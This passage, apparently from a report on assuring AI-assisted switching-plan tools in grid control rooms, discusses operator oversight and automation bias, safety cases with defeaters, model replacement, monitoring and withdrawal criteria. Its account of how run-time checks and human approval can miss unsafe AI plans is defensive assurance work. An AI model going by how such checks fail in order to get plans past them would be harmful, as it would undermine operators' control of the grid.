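The conflict may arise because "explanation" covers very different things. According to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, transparency can include both the predicted outcome of following the advice and the reasoning behind it. An operator can compare a predicted flow of 290 MW on line C with the line's rating and present flow, but a fluent paragraph about why the plan is sensible provides nothing to compare. Bye likewise expects more from explaining the reasons for a conclusion than from trying to explain an AI model's inner workings.

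Telling people about a tool's particular weakness looks more promising. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found a benefit in two experiments, the second with a heavier workload. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments with a medical setting that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. A utility could tell operators that the tool has trouble just after a breaker moves, which is more useful than reminding them that AI can make mistakes.

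These results do not justify hiding a forecast's uncertainty from operators. A 16 percent chance of overloading line C describes the grid, whereas a language model's confidence in its plan is a judgment about its own answer. Operators need the overload probability to decide whether the plan is worth the risk, but the utility still has to test whether they understand it.

### How much credit human approval deserves

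Many developers treat the operator's approval as the final safeguard. The best argument for this is that some operators already work safely with imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers' work is dependable even though their tools are not always dependable. The controllers know from experience where each tool fails, tell their colleagues and have ways to work around the failures. Bye adds that some design assumptions will always be wrong, so people must stay in the loop to handle what the designers didn't foresee.

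This argument applies when operators have long experience with a tool that fails in recognisable ways, and enough time and information to notice. A new language model may meet none of these conditions. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear work that even very accurate systems lead experts to check less and consider fewer possibilities. Stein adds that people may take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem. Stein writes mainly about safety reviews, which allow far more time than a control-room crew has.

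An operator may have too little time to give meaningful approval. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define the "Last Time To Decide" in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. In the running example, the deadline is minute 30 and a remedy takes five minutes to work, so the last time to decide is minute 25.

The operator also needs enough time to reject the AI's plan and prepare another. If reviewing the plan takes four minutes, and preparing another without the AI takes 12 as before, the AI's plan must arrive by minute 9 (30 − 5 − 12 − 4). If it arrives at minute 20, the operator can still reject it but won't have another ready in time.

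Operators get the most help from a tool when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least time to check it. The German rail network is piloting a dispatching assistant meant to help particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts between trains (Zieger and Richta, 2025). A test during a quiet period would overstate how well dispatchers can review its advice in those situations.

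The operator's information matters as much as the time they have to act. In the earlier example of a proposer and a checker that share an outdated grid model, about 1 plan in 900 was unsafe and passed the check. The next table adds an operator to this example, again with invented figures.

| Operator's situation | Unsafe plans that the operator approves |
|---|---|
| No time to review | About 1 in 900 |
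| Catches 9 in 10 other errors, but the display uses the same outdated grid model | About 1 in 990 |
| Has independent breaker readings, but trusts the tool too much and catches only half of all errors | About 1 in 1,800 |
| Has independent breaker readings and catches 9 in 10 of all errors | About 1 in 9,200 |

Most of the errors that get past the checker come from the shared grid model, so an operator who relies on information from that model will catch almost none of them, however careful they are. A less careful operator with independent readings catches more.

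Human approval can also make a system worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people often override correct advice because they can't tell when the AI is wrong. Validation should therefore compare the crew using the tool with both the crew alone and the checked tool alone. In the running example, an operator who rejects a good plan loses at least 12 minutes.

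An assessor should credit human approval only for the kinds of error that representative crews have caught in tests, with the time and information they would have in service. For any other kind of error, the assessor should assume that the operator will approve the faulty plan. The utility can still require approval in those cases, since an operator may notice an error that the tests didn't cover.

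### Requirements for the control room

Alarms for an approaching overload must work without the AI, so that operators are still warned if the AI reports nothing. If the AI filters alarms, operators should be able to see the full list, because they often recognise a fault from the pattern of alarms. The system should also warn the crew early when it is unlikely to find a good plan. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes a proposal for grid assistants that send such alarms in advance when confidence in their actions is low. In the running example, the display should count down to the last moment when the operator can still reject a plan and prepare another.

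The display should show the solver's flows and the switching steps beside the language model's summary, and take breaker positions from a separate source. If two components disagree, it should show both results, because a summary that hides the conflict removes the operator's best clue that something is wrong. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid control room, offers several options with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. The aim is to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Operators must be able to compare the options within the review period, so three may be more useful than ten.

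Operators should reach their own view of the problem before the plan appears. The form they use to select protected customers could include a space for the likely cause of the overload. Filling in that space would take perhaps a minute while the language model is working, and would make it easier to notice a plan that solves a different problem.

Training should cover the tool's known weaknesses and include cases in which it is wrong. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a system could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. This would create the hazard it was meant to prevent if used in a live control room, but it is a sensible simulator exercise. Crews should also practise accepting good advice quickly, or this training may teach them to distrust the tool.

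Finally, operators need regular practice without the tool. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed its work will still be able to step in. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do* describes a similar risk for loan officers, who may struggle with unusual applications after relying on AI recommendations for a long time. A utility can measure any loss of skill by timing crews as they prepare plans by hand, both before the tool enters service and regularly afterwards. If the average time rises from 12 minutes to 18, a plan must arrive by minute 3 instead of minute 9. Approval would then lose most of its value as a safeguard, even though the software had not changed.

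## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

Tests of the components, the assembled system and the crews produce hundreds of separate results, and someone has to decide whether those results justify putting the system into service. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. It should also show which parts of the reasoning still hold when a supplier replaces a model or the utility builds a new line.

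### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the solver rejects any load in the wrong unit". Evidence is an observation that supports a claim, such as a log in which the solver rejected all 20 test messages that gave a load as 0.8 instead of 80 MW. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The log alone shows only that the solver rejected those 20 messages. The argument is that the range check runs on every message before the solver uses the number, so the result can't depend on the state of the grid.

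A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false. For example, an operator reports that an approved plan overloaded line C.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The meter that testers relied on may have been faulty.
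- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The testers may have used only summer data for a claim about the whole year.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater with evidence or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a residual doubt must pose negligible risk, so recording a doubt is not enough to justify accepting it.

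### A safety case for the switching-plan system

The top claim has to state its own limits. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general wording, that a system used within its defined scope achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the versions, tasks, operating conditions, lines of authority and risk criteria as well. For the invented system, the claim might be:

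*When trained operators use version 4 of the switching-plan system to relieve lines A and C outside severe storms, overloads, accidental disconnections and live lines at work sites are no more frequent than when operators plan without it.*

"Version 4" means a fixed list of models, prompts, rules, data sources and settings. The claim excludes severe storms because the utility has records of only eight such storms. The system must therefore stop offering plans when a storm warning begins, so that operators don't receive plans in conditions the claim doesn't cover.

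These sub-claims support the top claim:

| Part | Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The flow exceeds the forecast by more than 16.45 MW in at most 5 percent of approved plans | Tests on separate heatwaves and outages; shadow mode |
| Causal model | A wrong cause can't make an unsafe plan pass the checks | Simulated interventions; tests with a false cause |
| Language model | In at least nine of ten scenarios, a plan passes the checks by minute 9 | Repeated and reworded scenarios |
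| Rule engine | It approves a plan only if every applicable rule allows it | Proof; plans written by experienced operators |
| Solver | The safety margin covers any difference between its flows and the meters | Reference cases; planned switching operations |
| Run-time checks | A plan shows "pass" only if the rule engine and solver have both passed it, and the fallback starts in time | Fault injection; replays |
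| Operators | Crews do at least as well with the tool as without it, even when its plan is wrong | Simulator tests with real crews |

Each interface needs a sub-claim of its own. Fault injection supplies most of the evidence.

| Interface | Sub-claim |
|---|---|
| Meters and breakers to the components and operator | Readings describe the grid as it is now |
| Forecaster to causal model and rule engine | Each forecast includes its uncertainty and is at most five minutes old |
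| Causal model to language model | The stated cause refers to equipment in the grid database |
| Language model to rule engine | The rule engine rejects missing or unreadable steps |
| Language model to solver | The solver rejects wrong units, unlikely loads and outdated layouts |
| Rule engine and solver to language model and operator | Every verdict carries its plan's number, and the operator sees the original |
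| Language model to operator | The switching steps always appear beside the summary |
| Operator to language model | Protected customers also go directly to the solver, on a form |
| Operator to breakers | An approval covers only the plan on display and the current layout |

The argument linking these claims is that an unsafe plan can take effect only if the checks pass it and the operator approves it. The checks depend on their inputs, so the sub-claim about them depends on the interface claims. No step assumes that the language model writes safe plans, and the sub-claim about the model covers only whether the tool is useful in time.

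Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends keeping this risk argument separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the testers' independence. Mixing the two tends to produce a long document in which readers can't find the main reasoning. Hawkins also separates out the claims that depend on daily operation. The control-room manager could then take responsibility for crew training without studying the proof of the rule engine.

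### One defeater answered and one left open

Suppose a reviewer objects that the language model might reverse two switching steps and cut off the substation partway through. The team can answer this defeater because the solver calculates flows after every step and rejected all 200 plans in which testers had reversed the steps. The 200 trials alone could not rule out a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent, but engineers have also proved that the software can't approve a plan unless every step has passed.

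Another reviewer points out that the language model, the checker and the operator's display all use the same grid model, so an outdated one would cause errors in all three. The existing tests don't cover this problem, because the testers always loaded an up-to-date model.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, which can hide this kind of problem. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) note that a tree doesn't show how one factor can weaken several branches. The grid model is one such factor, because it affects the branches for the solver, the run-time checks and the operators. In the earlier example with a careful operator, about 1 plan in 990 was unsafe and still approved. At 1,000 plans a year, that is about one a year, which is not negligible.

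The utility could feed breaker positions directly from the equipment to both the checker and the display. If the remaining errors were independent, the checker would miss 1 in 100 unsafe plans and the operator would miss 1 in 10 of those. About 1 plan in 100,000 would then be both unsafe and approved. The top claim lacks adequate support, and the system should stay in shadow mode, until the utility has made this change and tested it with an outdated grid model.

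Teams also need a record of each defeater that makes sense years later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. They propose a standard card and have tried it on two case studies, though not yet in a study with users. A simplified card for the open defeater might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | An outdated grid model misleads the language model, checker and display together |
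| When and who | A protection engineer raised it during the review of version 4 |
| Why it matters | About one unsafe approved plan a year |
| Where | Solver, run-time checks and operator's display |
| How to resolve it | Take breaker positions directly from the equipment |
| Remaining risk | A faulty position sensor |
| When to look again | After any change to a substation or to the grid database |

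### Three approaches to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby would base trust on simple guards because nobody fully understands learned components, and they say combining learned and symbolic AI doesn't solve this problem. They compare eight architectures and favour those with a conventional guard as the last safeguard. Other guards may use AI, but they get credit only for reducing how often the last one has to act. Nuclear plants use similar layers, in which one system runs the plant, another keeps it within limits and a third shuts it down. The shutdown system alone has to meet the plant's safety target.

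This approach does not require a failure probability for the AI, which regulators say nobody can calculate. It also lets engineers conclude more from the same amount of testing. If they know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another *n*. If they are already 95 percent confident that it has no dangerous faults, they can expect about 10*n*. With that confidence, just over five weeks without failure would support a rule engine's first year in service, and experience from that year would support the claim for later years. Learned components may not qualify, because engineers do not understand them well enough to have such confidence at the start.

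Bloomfield and Rushby didn't test the approach on a working system, and they end by recommending that someone build and evaluate one. In principle, it copes well with faults that arise only when components are combined, if someone can express those faults as limits on the final result. For example, a guard that stops overloads on line C works whether the cause is a wrong unit or an old layout, but it doesn't help with a misleading summary.

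Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, attribute modern aircraft failures to mistakes in working out what the system should do, and say that none came from software that failed to meet its specification. This is a good reason to spend more effort on claims about the interfaces between components than on another round of component tests.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the causes of uncertainty in the safety argument, which may lie in the stated operating conditions, the evidence or the step from evidence to claim. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would support more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

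In an invented example, hot weather raises the flow on line C and also lowers its rating from 300 to 280 MW. The contract caps the forecast at 283.5 MW, so a plan with a forecast of 283 MW would pass even though the line couldn't carry the load. A causal graph with arrows from temperature to both flow and rating would show that the requirement must use a rating that varies with temperature.

Burton and colleagues derived their proposal from an analysis of uncertainty and existing research, and expect it only to "go some way" towards closing the gaps. A causal model can represent effects that no component has on its own, but only if its developers have specified the right causal links.

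The Composable Assurance Framework, presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, automates much of the record-keeping. As Zhao describes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, it attaches a machine-readable claim to each component. The claim records the property, how developers measured it, the result, the conditions and where to find the evidence. A cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, ties the claim to one exact version of the component. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, which shows that the old claim doesn't apply.

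Rules then combine the claims. When 2,000 documents that are 80 percent accurate are added to 8,000 that are 95 percent accurate, a weighted average gives 92 percent for the whole collection. That figure is correct for the documents, but if half of users' questions concern the new ones, users encounter 87.5 percent accuracy. For two models that vote together, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their robustness scores as a cautious estimate. The same rule would be far from cautious in a pipeline, because four stages that are each right 95 percent of the time would get a combined score of 95 percent, although the earlier examples went as low as 58 percent.

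Zhao demonstrated the framework on one illustrative chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. The framework's live monitoring measures errors in the finished answers, so it can reveal the effects of an unanticipated interaction, which the rules for combining component scores can't do.

A utility could base its safety claims on guards, use causal models to look for missing requirements, and use machine-readable claims to track which evidence belongs to which version. It should not rely on the software that tracks the evidence to judge whether the system is safe.

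### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

A team that sets out to show that a system is safe may collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. Critics often cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, though the accident supports both sides of the argument. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that the accident report blamed safety cases for a "culture of paper safety". According to Hawkins, the same investigation concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care.

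One reply is that other forms of approval are also open to confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from this bias if it is such a big problem. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This is a fair defence of safety cases against other forms of approval, but it doesn't make any particular case more reliable.

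Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and reject the charge that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that research has shown this bias to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to avoid.

To reduce bias, Hawkins proposes that the team stop after each new level of claims to look for challenges before adding more detail. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump, which shows how to apply it but not how much bias it removes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. A countercase seems worth the effort for a control room, especially if a separate team writes it and has access to the raw test logs.

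Another problem is that language models can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the utility understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a system should first show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an assessor could ask the control-room manager what the system would do if a meter on line A stuck at 380 MW. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for an imaginary robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

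### What each change undermines

A safety case traditionally assumes a fairly stable system, stable evidence and people who manage each change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems make all three assumptions less reliable, because suppliers update models, developers edit prompts, and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. The table shows how different changes would affect the invented safety case.

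| Change | Claims it undermines | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Language model version | Language model, its interfaces, and operators | Repeated scenarios, fault injection, replays, shadow mode and crew tests |
| Prompt | The same, because one added sentence can change what the model passes on | Repeated scenarios and fault injection; crew tests if plans or summaries look different |
| Forecaster's training data | Forecaster and the run-time limits based on its errors | Calibration in each operating regime, a new calculation of the margin, and replays |
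| Rule base | Rule engine, run-time checks, and any classifier whose labels the rules use | Searches for contradictions and gaps, proof, plans to accept and reject, and each label |
| Causal graph | Causal model and its message to the language model | Implied independences, simulated interventions and false causes |
| Plant, such as a new line or solar park | Forecaster, causal model, solver, and all results from the old simulator | Comparisons with meters, calibration, interventions and replays |
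| Operating procedure | Operators, time limits, and models trained on logs of operators' actions | Crew timings, crew tests and checks of the forecaster and causal model |

After every change, the utility should also run a short fixed set of whole-system tests, since an improved component can make the system worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new version directly with the one before it and recording when the team collected each result. A claim about relative safety is often easier to support than one about absolute safety. But ten updates that each look "nearly as safe" as the last could add up to a large decline, so the utility should also compare every version with the one it originally approved.

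Zhao's framework saves time by rechecking only the parts that depend on the changed component. This works if the record of dependencies is complete. For example, a changed operating procedure can alter the forecaster's next training data without modifying any file the forecaster uses, so an automatic search could easily miss the dependency.

### A worked case: the vendor replaces the language model

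Suppose the vendor announces that it will withdraw the language model in 90 days and offers a newer one with better benchmark scores. Every other component stays the same.

The utility can test the replacement model properly only if it has pinned the old one, so that the system keeps using exactly that version until the utility decides to change it. The pin should also cover the prompt, the model's settings and any software that converts its output. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract has to forbid silent updates and guarantee enough notice of changes. A model that runs on the utility's own computers is easier to pin, but the utility then has to maintain it.

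The proof of the rule engine and the evidence for the solver's calculations still hold because both cover any plan the new model might write. The forecaster's accuracy on ordinary data is also unaffected. However, its sub-claim concerns approved plans, and a model that favours different lines could change which forecasts those plans depend on. The utility should therefore recheck the forecast errors for approved plans.

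The vendor is unlikely to supply the missing evidence. Barrett and colleagues write that customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model, on which they could build their own, but that leading AI developers don't currently provide one.

In the utility's scenarios, the new model at first looks safer. These invented figures are for 10,000 plans:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
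| Unsafe plans that the checks catch | 98 | 40 |
| Unsafe plans that ignore a written restriction and pass the checks | 2 | 6 |
| **All unsafe plans** | **100** | **46** |

A typical restriction is a maintenance note such as "don't operate breaker 7 today". The new model writes shorter plans and ignores such notes more often. The rule engine doesn't receive the notes, so it can't reject plans that violate them. Total errors have fallen by more than half, but three times as many unsafe plans now reach the operator marked "pass".

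A random sample would probably miss this. In 3,000 trials, the utility should expect 0.6 such plans from the old model and 1.8 from the new one, too few to tell the models apart. If 1 request in 50 comes with a restriction, the old model ignores 1 percent of restrictions and the new one ignores 3 percent. If testers write 300 scenarios that each contain a restriction, they should expect about three failures from the old model and nine from the new one. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would fail nine or more times in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests. At ten minutes a plan, an expert could judge all 300 in 50 hours.

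The new model also increases the time for each planning attempt from 2.5 to 3.5 minutes. The system allows three attempts, so the third would finish at 10.5 minutes, after the 9-minute limit that leaves the crew time to reject the plan and prepare another.

The utility responds by adding a field to the operator's form that sends forbidden breakers directly to the rule engine, and by limiting the language model to two attempts. Both fixes change the system, so engineers repeat the fault injection on the form and recount how often the model produces a plan that passes within two attempts. If it succeeds less than nine times in ten, the language model's sub-claim fails and the new version can't enter service.

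Crews then test the new version in the simulator, with a few unsafe plans hidden among the good ones, because some of what they learned about where the old model tends to go wrong no longer applies. Meanwhile, the new model runs in shadow mode beside the old one. If the 90 days end before the tests do, the utility has to work without a language model for a while. The standard plans and the crews' own planning skills must therefore be good enough for months of use, not just for a brief fault.

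### Monitoring the system in service

Demand shifts, meters age and operators start phrasing requests differently, all without anyone announcing a change. The utility can detect many of these changes by tracking what happens at each interface: how many messages the solver rejects and why, how often calculated flows differ from meter readings, how long plans take and how often operators reject them. A sudden fall in rejections deserves as much attention as a rise, because a check may have stopped working.

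The utility should calculate its alarm levels. If the forecaster is still calibrated, the flow on line A should exceed the forecast by more than 16.45 MW about 5 percent of the time, or ten times on average in a month with 200 well-separated occasions. An alarm set at 18 cases a month would then sound falsely about once in seven years. The utility should keep a separate count for approved plans, although those cases will accumulate much more slowly.

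After an incident or near miss, investigators need the version of every component, the messages the components exchanged, the results of the checks, the operator's decision and what happened on the grid. The 2023 failure of UK flight planning lasted longer partly because the log didn't identify the flight plan that had caused it. Once investigators know what happened, they should find the claim that the incident contradicts and record a new defeater against it. Gohar and colleagues emphasise that defeaters keep emerging during audits and maintenance, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends addressing the most significant defeaters first.

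### Rolling back and withdrawing the system

When a utility rolls back to an earlier version, it should restore the whole approved set of components, prompts and limits, because the old language model may not work safely with the new form or a different margin. The earlier version must also still suit the grid. If a solar park has opened since engineers last tested that version, its forecaster could be poorly calibrated, and the rollback would fix one fault but introduce another. Engineers should therefore keep testing the rollback version and practise switching to it.

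In Zhao's example, the system alerts engineers when more than 3 percent of live answers are wrong and automatically restores the previous version above 4 percent. A control room needs more caution, because a switch halfway through a plan could leave the operator with a display that no longer matches the grid. It would be safer to stop offering new plans immediately and restore the previous version after the operator has completed or reversed the current plan. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat the distribution of updates as a source of risk, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world. A utility with a main and a backup control room should never update both on the same day.

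The utility should agree on criteria for withdrawal before the system enters service, while nobody yet depends on it. For the invented system, they might be:

- Suspend the system immediately if an unsafe plan appears with the verdict "pass", if the checker loses its independent breaker readings, or if the log can't show which version produced a plan.
- Suspend it if the forecast alarm sounds in two consecutive months, until engineers have found the cause and recalculated the margin.
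- Suspend it if crews take so long to prepare a plan by hand that the tool can no longer deliver its own plan early enough for them to reject it.
- Withdraw it if a serious defeater remains unanswered after 90 days, or if the vendor ends support and no replacement has passed the tests.

Operators should be able to switch the tool off at any time without giving a reason. After a suspension, a named person outside the project team should decide whether to switch it back on, having read the new defeater and the evidence that addresses it.
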